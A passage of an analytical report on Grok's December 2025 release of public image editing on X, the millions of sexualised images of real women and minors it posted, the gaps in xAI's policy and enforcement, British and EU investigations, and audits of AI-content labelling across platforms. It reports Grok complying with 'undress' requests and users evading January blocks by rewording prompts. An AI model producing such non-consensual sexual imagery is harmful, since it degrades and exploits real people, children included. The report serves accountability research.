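xAI's acceptable use policy, which took effect on 2 January 2025, prohibited depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner", sexualising or exploiting children, and violating a person's privacy or right to publicity (the legal right to control how others use one's name and likeness) (xAI, 2025). Users who broke the policy could lose their accounts. X had separate rules for posts. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) quotes a January 2026 statement in which X claimed to "continue to have zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

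The ban on sexualising children already covered what happened. The rules on adults covered it less clearly. Editing a stranger's photograph so that she appears in a bikini is unwanted and degrading, but many people would not call the result pornographic. The privacy clause might cover it, though the policy did not explain how.

The company has since closed this gap by banning "undressing or nudifying real persons" and otherwise altering someone's likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), from a service that tracks companies' terms, records the clause from 12 July 2026. The August version, published under the company's current name, SpaceXSI (2026), still includes it.

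The 2025 policy also set rules for how people could use Grok, but it did not commit xAI to building a model that refused prohibited requests. The law firm Taylor Wessing concluded in January 2026 that xAI did not appear to enforce the terms regularly.

### How xAI relaxed its controls in 2025

xAI had at first been cautious about sexual material. It advised staff on several teams to skip it when they reviewed data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it, according to the *Washington Post* journalists Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. In spring 2025 the company asked the people who label Grok's training data to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and violent content. By summer it had changed the advice, and one person who worked on the image generator had permission to label AI-made nudes. From the spring onwards, that person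 often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This is one worker's impression and not a measurement.

In July 2025 xAI released a new version of its image and video generator with a "spicy" mode. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* describes this mode as removing protections on adult content. Musk later said that in the US, with the adult setting on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". A model that can draw imaginary adults can also draw real ones, so even if there is a reasonable case for treating them differently, xAI needs a reliable way to tell which a user has requested. An uploaded photograph is a strong sign that the person is real, and xAI could have used it as a reason to refuse.

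According to two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues, X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in messages, that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might be illegal. X's filters were poorly suited to catching these images because they typically found child sexual abuse material by matching known images, and a newly edited picture has no match. Common ownership of X and xAI should have made it easier to stop the images before anyone posted them, but the safety teams had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI, which controlled the model.

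The public was also alerted in June 2025, when a post on X about Grok editing photographs of real women, including to undress them, drew more than 27 million views.

xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. That team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so the figure does not count everyone who might have worked on image abuse. Much of the remaining responsibility lay with a small group of senior staff who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced their departures in early December, the month in which xAI merged its editing tools into X. Musk, meanwhile, was pressing staff to raise "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok.

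This account comes from more than half a dozen former employees, people familiar with Musk's thinking, and documents. Some sources were anonymous, and former employees can have grievances. But the *Post* obtained a copy of the waiver, and the June post was public on X. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the newspaper's detailed questions.

### The release and the first nine days

X introduced the editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. Users could ask Grok in a public post to alter a photograph, and Grok's account would post the result in a public reply. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the *Post* that no other image-editing service worked like this. Apps that make fake nudes had existed for years, but their users had to find the app and then find somewhere to post the picture, whereas Grok took requests and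 posted the results on X, which already had an audience.

Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. The new image-editing feature and Musk's publicity for it are likelier causes of the surge than "spicy" mode. Taylor Wessing cites reports that blamed that mode, but it had already been available for about five months.

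By 2 January Grok had published sexualised images of minors, which Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) described as "in apparent violation of its own acceptable use policy". Grok's account posted an apology for one such image, but this was chatbot text, not a company statement. The company did not answer reporters' questions.

### What the two estimates counted

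The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the group that had tested voice-cloning tools in 2024, and the *New York Times* each estimated how many of the images were sexualised. They used different periods and definitions:

| | CCDH | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| Images examined | A random sample of 20,000 | 525,000, posted from 1 to 7 January |
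| Method | An AI tool | Two AI models, with staff checking a selection |
| People counted | Men, women and children | Women |
| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

CCDH extrapolated its totals from a sample in which each image represented about 230 on X. The group classed 12,995 sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, which gives about 3 million. It found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which gives about 23,000. Sampling error hardly affects the larger figure, but the smaller one, based on only 101 cases, could plausibly lie anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Classification errors by the AI tool could push either figure further in either direction.

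Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. Musk's bikini picture would probably count under this definition. The *Times* left out men and used a conservative threshold, which may explain most of the difference between the two results.

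Neither study could establish consent, because neither had the original photographs or knew what the people in them had agreed to. CCDH did not consider the requests, so its total includes pictures of people Grok invented. Some adult-content creators had also asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves to promote their accounts. The estimates are therefore not counts of victims or of illegal images. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This overstates the evidence, because CCDH's figure is an extrapolation and covers images that appear to sexualise children, some of which may not meet the legal definition.

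Both studies also left out images that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website, because they counted only what Grok posted publicly on X. Even if only one in ten of the *Times*'s 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not consented, Grok would have published 180,000 such images in nine days.

X was slow to remove what Grok had posted. Holyrood reports that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January. Even after a post came down, anyone with the image's direct URL could open it, according to Engadget.

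### What the January limits stopped

X first limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying subscribers, on 8 January according to the *Times* or 9 January according to Nolan (2026). The number of images fell significantly. But as with ElevenLabs' similar limit on voice cloning, a subscription doesn't show consent, in this case from the woman in the photograph. Critics also accused X of charging for abuse.

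On 14 January X restricted Grok's image features. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the company's announcement of "technological measures" to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The block also applied to subscribers. X said it would also stop users from creating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing where such images are illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app.

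Journalists soon found gaps in the restrictions. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's public account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, while its app and website continued to make sexual images in private. TechSpot describes a test by The Verge in which X users in Britain with free accounts could still undress real women in images, often by rewording the request. Taylor Wessing cites reports that on the morning of 15 January users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. The *Post* found that American users of the Grok app could still create such images after the announcement.

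The problem continued after January. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that an investigation found in June that Grok's platform still hosted explicit AI-made content. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it the person had not consented, a weakness that can be found without an attacker's skill.

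Blocking by location also fell short of the company's own policy. xAI had banned pornographic likenesses everywhere, but the new limits on creating images applied only where the law required them. This does little to protect the person in the picture, since someone in a country without such a law could still alter a photograph of a woman in London. Countries disagree about what adults may publish, and British law doesn't require a platform to restrict what people elsewhere can see, so X can reasonably defend limiting nudity in general by location. That argument is much weaker for pictures of real people altered without their consent, which the company condemned in its own statement on "non-consensual nudity" without mentioning borders.

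### The companies' defence

X first held users responsible. At the start of January its Safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He added that Grok made images only when users asked and refused anything illegal. He said "adversarial hacking" might occasionally make it do something unexpected, which the company would fix at once.

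Musk's statement about naked children could be true without answering CCDH's estimate, which covered sexualised images, most of which might not show nudity. People who ask for such pictures do deserve blame, but Grok's account published the results, so X was not just hosting what users had made elsewhere. Hacking is a poor explanation for millions of images that people obtained with ordinary requests.

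The companies' terms made it harder for victims to seek a remedy. Belanger (2026) warned in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* that a woman who asked Grok to delete a fake of herself might have to bring any lawsuit in the company's chosen court.

The four dates for Grok are out of their usual order:

| | Sexualised pictures of real people |
|---|---|
| Public release of the capability | "Spicy" mode in July 2025; editing for every X user on 29 December 2025 |
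| First documented misuse | June 2025, with earlier tools |
| Rule that covers it | 2 January 2025 for children and pornographic likenesses; an explicit ban on undressing people by 12 July 2026 |
| Working enforcement | Partial on X from 14 January 2026; not established for Grok's app |

The rule preceded the December feature by almost a year, and about seven months passed between the June post and the first serious block. The usual argument that companies learn about misuse after release doesn't help xAI much, because its policy had already named the worst misuse, X's staff had warned about it, and millions of people had seen examples before the wider release. If the *Post*'s account is right, the company also loosened its controls without changing the written ban, so comparing versions of the policy would not have revealed the change.

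### Investigations in Britain and the EU

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining whether X took appropriate steps to keep users from seeing illegal intimate images and child abuse material, and whether it removed them quickly (Ofcom, 2026). It is also examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to the service, as British law requires. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block a site.

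According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact, offers search or produces pornography, so many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. Ofcom could therefore examine Grok's account on X but not xAI, even though users could still make such images in Grok's own app.

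In February and March Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. By October the regulator had not announced whether it believed X had broken the law. Its 14 October update, in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom stopped examining X's duties to protect children from harmful content so that it could decide the rest of the case sooner. It had found that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X in certain circumstances. X had fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the Grok reports that prompted the investigation. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

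Narrowing the case made sense, because child sexual abuse images and sexual fakes of non-consenting adults are illegal content whatever the viewer's age. But nine months after opening an investigation it called a matter of the highest priority, Ofcom was still deciding whether it had grounds to accuse X of anything. X had imposed its first two sets of limits by the third day of the investigation, which suggests that publicity and the threat of penalties moved the company faster than the formal process could.

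In late January, days after CCDH published its estimate, the European Commission opened its own investigation into whether X's deployment of Grok broke the Digital Services Act (DSA), including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised, exposing citizens in the EU to serious harm". In July it approved X's plan to correct DSA violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but the Grok investigation was still open in December.

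California's attorney general is also investigating, and plaintiffs have sued. Vergnolle cites allegations that xAI trained its model on child sexual abuse material and failed to install "industry-standard guardrails". She also cites a report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. These are accusations, and the one about motive would be especially hard to prove. Downloads of Grok's app rose by 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December, but this does not show that the company planned the scandal.

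### What X's risk reports left out

Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied how the DSA applies to Grok, found that X's failure to assess Grok's risks began before the editing feature. X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, and none of them mentioned Grok.

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and identified three variants of Grok. She concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. X might argue that Grok is a separate product from a separate company. Vergnolle's argument is strongest for Grok's public account, which answered users and posted pictures on X. It is more open to dispute for the standalone app, where people could make images without using X.

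A report written before December 2025 could have assessed Grok, even though the feature did not yet exist. By June, people on X were already complaining about how Grok handled women's photographs. Had X included Grok, its staff would have had to describe the risk and any measures against it in a document that the Commission could check, which would have put pressure on management that the staff's internal warnings did not.

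According to Vergnolle, the reports also treated child protection narrowly, concentrating on age checks and keeping minors off the platform. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but judged that X's controls were managing it and classed its spread as low risk. Those controls relied heavily on matching known images, so an assessment that included a tool for making new ones would have had to address the controls' main weakness.

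The Commission has already fined a company for this kind of omission. The online marketplace Temu had based its assessment on general information about e-commerce instead of the risks of its own service, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). On 3 December, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements, including ones with AI-made impersonations of public figures, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Meta proceedings had opened about two and a half years earlier, in April 2024. At the same pace, the Commission would not reach preliminary findings about Grok until 2028.

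### The EU's ban and the case for enforcing older law

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also had a law aimed at the tools, an AI Act amendment that bans nudification apps (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), it prohibits selling or using an AI system that produces lifelike images, video or audio depicting a recognisable person's intimate parts, or depicting that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

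The EU ban is broader than the word "nudification" suggests. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that a provider may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such material, for example software that detects abuse. The ban therefore covers general chatbots like Grok as well as apps built only to make fake nudes. The ban that the British government was planning in January 2026 concerned apps built solely for that purpose, so it would probably not have covered Grok.

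The EU ban would not cover everything that CCDH counted, because a picture of a woman edited into an ordinary bikini shows neither her intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. Many of the 3 million images would probably have been lawful under the ban, even if the women in them had objected. By July, the company had adopted a rule against altering anyone's likeness into a "sexual context", which is wider than the ban.

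Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition. The DSA already obliged X to identify the risks of its service, and the regulator could already fine X. If the Commission can't secure consequences over sexual images of children, where illegality is least in doubt, she sees little hope for harder cases such as disinformation. She argues that Grok lacked safeguards because the company had removed them or never built them, so a new legal duty would do little unless somebody enforced it.

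Early evidence on the ban partly supports her. On 3 December, the day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but the operators had known for months that it was coming and had evidently not withdrawn.

Those sites are also the best argument for new law. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. "Associated" is a broad category, and the sites were actively hosting manipulated images of only eight members. For another 22, they found "gateway" pages that put a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's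 biography or portrait.

Shultz and colleagues make three criticisms of the EU's existing rules. Regulators act only after the harm, victims have to find and report the images themselves, and the strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the abuse is on small sites that are often based abroad. The first criticism does not really fit X, since the DSA required X to look for risks in advance and X left Grok out. The third is correct, and enforcement against X would not close an offshore site with a few thousand visitors. The researchers therefore want the new ban to cover gateway pages and the misuse of models that anyone can download. They also want duties for the app stores, payment firms and hosting companies that these services depend on.

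On the day the ban took effect, the Commission began by asking three of those intermediaries, Apple, Google and Meta, what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026). In January, 28 women's groups and other advocacy organisations had publicly asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. Both companies prohibited apps that make such images and had removed similar apps from smaller developers, but they left X and Grok available. This suggests that store rules, too, are easier to apply to a small developer than to Musk.

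Vergnolle therefore has the better argument about Grok. X was large enough to fall under the DSA's strictest duties, and its own policy already covered the worst of the harm, so regulators could act without a new ban. The new ban is more useful against developers without a large platform, and against Grok's app if a court ever accepted that it was separate from X.

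## What forty platforms' rules, transparency reports and audits show

Journalists and regulators watch Meta, X, OpenAI and ElevenLabs more closely than most companies, so these four companies' failures may be unusually well documented but not typical. Other platforms' published rules are a first way to check whether they are typical.

### The rules of forty platforms in mid-2025

Between April and June 2025, Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago collected what 40 popular social media platforms had published about AI content. They took half the platforms from an earlier study of content moderation and half from a ranking of the most popular websites. Their software started from each platform's policy, help and news pages, followed links to other pages that mentioned AI, and gathered 2,518 pages. Two researchers then discarded irrelevant material, leaving 431 passages from 29 platforms.

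Twenty-seven of the forty platforms explained how they govern AI content. The 13 that didn't were Bluesky, Eporner, Erome, Fandom, Goodreads, Imgur, LiveJournal, ResearchGate, Steam's community site, Substack, TradingView, Tumblr and XVideos. Most are smaller or more specialised than Facebook or YouTube, but three are pornography sites, where sexual deepfakes are an obvious risk. Substack had no published rules on AI content even though it offered users its own AI tool.

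The other 27 described six kinds of measure:

| Measure | Platforms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applying existing rules to AI content | 25 | SoundCloud bans impersonation, "including through artificial intelligence" |
| Disclosure and labels | 18 | YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic altered media |
| Information and controls for users | 17 | Pixiv lets people hide AI work from their search results |
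| Controls on the platform's own AI tools | 14 | TikTok labels what users make with its AI Alive tool |
| Limits on earning money | 6 | Medium keeps AI writing out of its paid programme |
| Extra limits on posting | 5 | Stack Overflow bans AI-generated questions and answers |

Meta's approach was typical in most respects. Platforms usually added AI as another example under their existing rules and relied on users to disclose it. Only nine defined AI content, and their definitions differed. TikTok's covered anything modified by machine learning, while Pixiv's covered only work made mostly by AI. Penalties were rarer than disclosure rules. Five platforms threatened to punish users who repeatedly failed to disclose AI content, and Meta owns three of them. Meta's penalties therefore went further than most, though the Oversight Board found them too vague.

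The strictest rules came from platforms whose value depends on human knowledge or craft. Yelp bans reviews that people draft or revise with AI, and Medium will not promote fully AI-generated articles. Stack Overflow, which bans AI-generated posts, tested a banner reminding users of the rule. The number of posts flagged as AI-generated fell, and the rate at which people answered questions did not change significantly.

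One member of the team works at Google, which owns YouTube, and Google funded the study. The researchers have published their data, so others can check the counts. They also recommend that regulators require platforms to have explicit AI policies, which Google has no obvious reason to want. The study's main weakness is that it is a single snapshot and doesn't record when each platform adopted its rules, so it can't measure how far the rules lagged behind the tools. It shows only that a third of these platforms still had no published AI rule more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Gao told the University of Chicago in July 2026 that policy oversight "is just catching up right now".

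### Limits on reach and pay since then

In mid-2025, limits on recommending or paying for AI content were mostly confined to platforms for writers and artists. Larger services adopted them in 2026. Wholly AI-generated videos are no longer eligible for recommendation on Spotlight, the short-video feed of Snapchat, which was not among the forty platforms, according to Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (31 July 2026). According to The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*, people can still upload such videos, their followers can still see them, and clips edited with Snap's own AI tools remain eligible.

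LinkedIn had already started to reduce the reach of what it considers "AI slop", or low-quality AI content. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* reports that LinkedIn leaves these posts up but often shows them only to the poster's direct contacts. In late July, LinkedIn added a button for reporting posts that seem like AI slop, according to SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting ‘AI slop’ after previously encouraging it* (2026).

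YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under a policy on "inauthentic content", and in July clarified which AI-assisted videos can still earn money. Gupta (2026) describes both changes in a survey, *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, but the title overstates the agreement. Meta introduced automatic disclosure on advertisements, and Google added a panel explaining how an advertisement was made. Gupta also writes that Reddit has no platform-wide AI policy. That is true of ordinary AI posts, which Reddit leaves to volunteer moderators, but in 2025 Gao and colleagues found a site-wide ban on sharing links to apps that make nude images of real people.

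Snapchat, by contrast, loosened several quality requirements in its pay rules in April, according to *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content* (Duong, 2026). For example, a creator's face no longer had to be visible throughout a video.

These limits target dull or mass-produced content more than deception. Snap's rule would not cover a video like that of the Muslim health campaigner, because that video was an altered version of a real interview. It would reduce the reach of wholly invented war footage only if Snap recognised the footage as AI-made. Limiting reach therefore depends on detection as much as labelling does, and honest creators lose their audience when the company makes mistakes.

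### What auditors found when they counted labels

Meta, LinkedIn and Google promised in 2024 to help users recognise AI content. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the Washington Post made a video with Sora in October 2025, checked that it carried content credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which did not mention AI and appeared in a description they had to click to open. The test used one clip, and Meta and Pinterest had promised to use credentials only for images, but TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use them to label AI video.

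The same month, Indicator published the results of a much larger test. Over three weeks it put 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and said labelling would improve.

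When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, every platform except Instagram had improved. Many of the remaining failures came from incompatible metadata. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, whose tag it didn't check.

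Uploading fresh files is an easy test because nobody has tried to remove the signals that generators put in them. To study what viewers actually see, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. They searched for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and five connected with AI. Three of the researchers examined a random 500 posts and identified 75 deepfakes under the EU's definition, which covers realistic fakes of places and events as well as people.

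| Test | What the auditors checked | Labelled | Results by platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 | YouTube only |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 AI posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) | Pinterest did best, at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos on five platforms | No single total | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
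| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 (61%) | Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes found with the risk words | 14 (33%) | At least half unlabelled on every platform |

Labels tended to appear where viewers needed them least. Deepfakes that the researchers found by searching for AI-related words carried labels much more often than the 43 found by searching for risk words, though creators in the first group had often announced the use of AI themselves. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views, so few were obscure posts like the altered Biden video.

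The 33% figure comes from only 43 posts, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about a fifth to nearly half. The researchers also counted a post as fake only when they saw clear signs, and five posts they had judged genuine or unclear carried a platform's AI label. They presumably missed other convincing fakes, labelled or not.

Automatic labelling has improved. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study of AI-run TikTok accounts from August 2025, which found that TikTok had labelled about 1% of the posts and creators had labelled 30%. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' own sample a year later, creators had added only about 40% of the labels on TikTok and Instagram. YouTube's labels became much more common on videos uploaded after May 2026, when it introduced a detection system that doesn't rely on metadata. Creators can remove labels that this system adds by mistake, which few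 platforms allowed in 2025.

Progress isn't steady, though. In March YouTube labelled everything that Indicator had made with OpenAI's models, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. One video is weak evidence, and YouTube may have missed it because it was made in a different way with OpenAI's products.

The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) quotes Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation, a technology non-profit, who said the platforms "should have been prepared". The criticism is fair for the companies that had promised labels, because Indicator's first test came 20 months after Meta's announcement and used popular generators that mostly marked their own output. Meta's failures with labels are fairly typical of large platforms, and by September Instagram was doing better than the other three on fresh uploads.

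### What the companies' figures can show

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post must give the user its reasons and send a copy to a public EU database. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, examined the entries that companies tagged as synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. Meta's three platforms filed about 98% of the roughly 153 million entries. Companies reported about 130 million removals and 19 million demotions, but only 1.4 million labels.

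Companies seem to leave most AI labels out of the database, so those figures may overstate how much more often platforms remove AI content than label it. Almost all of Instagram's entries for synthetic media record removal or demotion, yet 19% of the Instagram posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with risk words had an AI label, and Instagram itself had applied more than half of those labels. Companies may leave labels out because they don't regard an informative label as a restriction they must report.

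The removals are also hard to interpret. The tag describes the content, not the reason for acting, so a company that deletes an AI picture as spam can add to the total. Each entry records one decision, and several may concern the same item. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok and YouTube don't seem to use the tag, so it can't be used to compare the largest video platforms. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) adds that earlier researchers found that companies omitted optional details from the database and that their entries were significantly inconsistent with their own transparency reports.

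Meta, TikTok and YouTube also publish enforcement reports, which mostly count content the companies removed. A common measure is the share of this content that software found before any user complained, such as the 96% that Facebook reported for nudity in 2018. The share leaves out whatever the company missed, so a platform that finds ten fakes, all by software, and misses a thousand would score 100%.

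The EU's code of conduct on disinformation, which Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have signed, has a similar weakness as evidence. Signatories commit to keeping policies against manipulative uses of generative AI, warning users and looking for such content. Their reports on these commitments can list what they did without showing how many fakes got through. A company's choice of what to cover also matters. X, for example, left Grok out of its risk reports.

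Measuring lag would take several figures that companies publish only in part:

| Figure | What it would show | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Labels applied, by date and type | When labelling began to work | Overall totals from Meta and TikTok; the Oversight Board's request for quarterly totals of high-risk labels, which Meta was still assessing in May 2026 |
| Posts that should have had a label | What share the platform catches | Outside estimates from small samples |
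| Time from upload or first report to action | How long enforcement takes | Dates for single posts, mostly from Oversight Board rulings |
| Genuine posts labelled or demoted by mistake | What detection costs honest users | Anecdotes, such as the photographers' complaints in 2024 |
| Views before the platform acted | How many people saw the fake without a warning | View counts for single posts and small samples |

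TikTok's total shows the problem with the first row. TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to the marketing firm Make Influence. But that total includes labels that creators added themselves, and without knowing how many AI videos are on TikTok, nobody can tell whether most of them are labelled or only a small fraction.

LinkedIn's figures on AI slop are of limited use. TechSpot reports that users had flagged posts as slop more than a million times within weeks, and that the company said views of such content had fallen by 40%. The 40% covers only content that LinkedIn's system classifies as slop, and LinkedIn hasn't said whether the total amount of AI content is falling. In May it reported 94% accuracy in early tests but gave no data on false positives, according to Creative Collaboration's *LinkedIn cracks down on AI slop with 94% detection accuracy*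 (2026).

Two detectors with the same accuracy can make very different errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are slop. A detector that catches only 40 of them and flags no human posts is right about 940 posts, or 94%, even though it misses most of the slop. A detector that catches all 100 but also flags 60 human posts is equally accurate, even though more than a third of the posts it flags are human.

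### Whether general rules are enough

The 13 platforms without AI rules may not have needed any. *Moderating Synthetic Content* (Fisher, Howard and Kira, 2024) argues that platforms should judge content by the harm it does, regardless of the technology behind it. Meta took a similar position when it refused to write a separate standard for AI content.

They first reject a ban on all synthetic media, because platforms can't reliably detect it and much of it is valuable to the people who make and see it. They approve of labels but consider them a limited solution, since dishonest users won't apply them and some content is harmful even with a label. They consider the remaining option, special rules against harmful AI content, arbitrary. They give the example of a post claiming that geologists recommend eating a small rock every day, which is equally dangerous whether a person or a chatbot wrote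 it, if readers don't know the source. A fake recording of a politician plotting election fraud can likewise disrupt a vote however someone made it.

They also think special rules tend to be too narrow. Meta's 2020 rule covered only invented speech in video, and rules against misleading media can miss sexual deepfakes, which hurt the victim even when everyone knows they are fake. A platform that tried to close every such gap would end up duplicating its whole rulebook for AI, so it would do better to extend and enforce the rules it has.

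Meta's 2020 rule did not cover the altered Biden video, partly because its maker had not used AI. The Oversight Board cited a comment from Fisher and colleagues when it criticised that rule. In the campaigner's case, Meta's rule on manipulated imagery did not cover invented conduct, but the Board found that Meta's general bullying policy did. Meta's ban on celebrity fraud already covered the fake Ronaldo advertisement, so reviewers needed permission to enforce it rather than a new rule.

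The Haifa video is a harder case for critics of AI-specific rules. Meta removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes, and even the Board agreed that this video could stay up. Lowering that threshold for everyone would mean deleting many honest mistakes. The right response was a prominent label saying that the footage was fabricated, and Meta could require one only because it had a rule on manipulated media. That rule didn't need to mention AI, since Meta's "High Risk" label also covers ordinary editing. The case therefore doesn't weaken the critics' objection to AI-specific rules, but it does count against the idea that rules written for other content are always enough.

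The Instagram impersonation video poses a different problem, because the Board treated AI impersonation as itself a sign of missing consent. Fisher and colleagues could answer that Meta should add this sign to its existing rule, and they accept that some platforms' rules on intimate images need clarifying. But the addition would have to mention AI or fabrication, so a rule that left out how images are made would give reviewers worse guidance.

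Their argument covers only platforms and leaves enforcement aside. A developer has to decide which requests its model will refuse before there is a finished post whose harm it could judge. Even if ElevenLabs had banned all harmful speech, it could still have cloned Biden's voice for Kramer, who needed only to describe the job innocently. Requiring a recorded statement of consent, which is a rule about technology, would have been more useful than a general rule about harm.

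Grok's public account on X falls between the two because the bot both made and posted the images. Fisher and colleagues argue that platforms can restrict harmful posts by bots more readily than the same posts by people, since bots have no right to free speech. They place the duty to prevent harm on whoever builds a bot or runs its account, which in Grok's case was X's own corporate group.

The 2026 limits on AI slop also don't fit a rule based on harm. A single dull AI video hurts nobody, and Snap says its aim is to favour human creators. Fisher and colleagues consider whether a flood of harmless synthetic content could distort people's view of the world. They reply that human content can do the same, for example when a feed shows students only as angry protesters. The risk of distortion is a good reason for platforms to take care over what they recommend, but it doesn't justify favouring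 work by people.

A missing AI rule is therefore weak evidence of a gap. Gao and colleagues looked only for pages that mentioned AI, so their survey can't show whether the 13 platforms where they found none had a gap. To find out, someone would have to check whether each site's general rules on impersonation and intimate images clearly cover a person who never posed for the picture. On a pornography site, a ban on "images shared without consent" could leave both the victim and the reviewer unsure whether it covers a synthetic image. One added sentence would settle that. Gao and colleagues recommend a page listing all of a platform's AI-related rules, which would help victims find the sentence without creating a second set of rules.

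## What would let rules be ready before release

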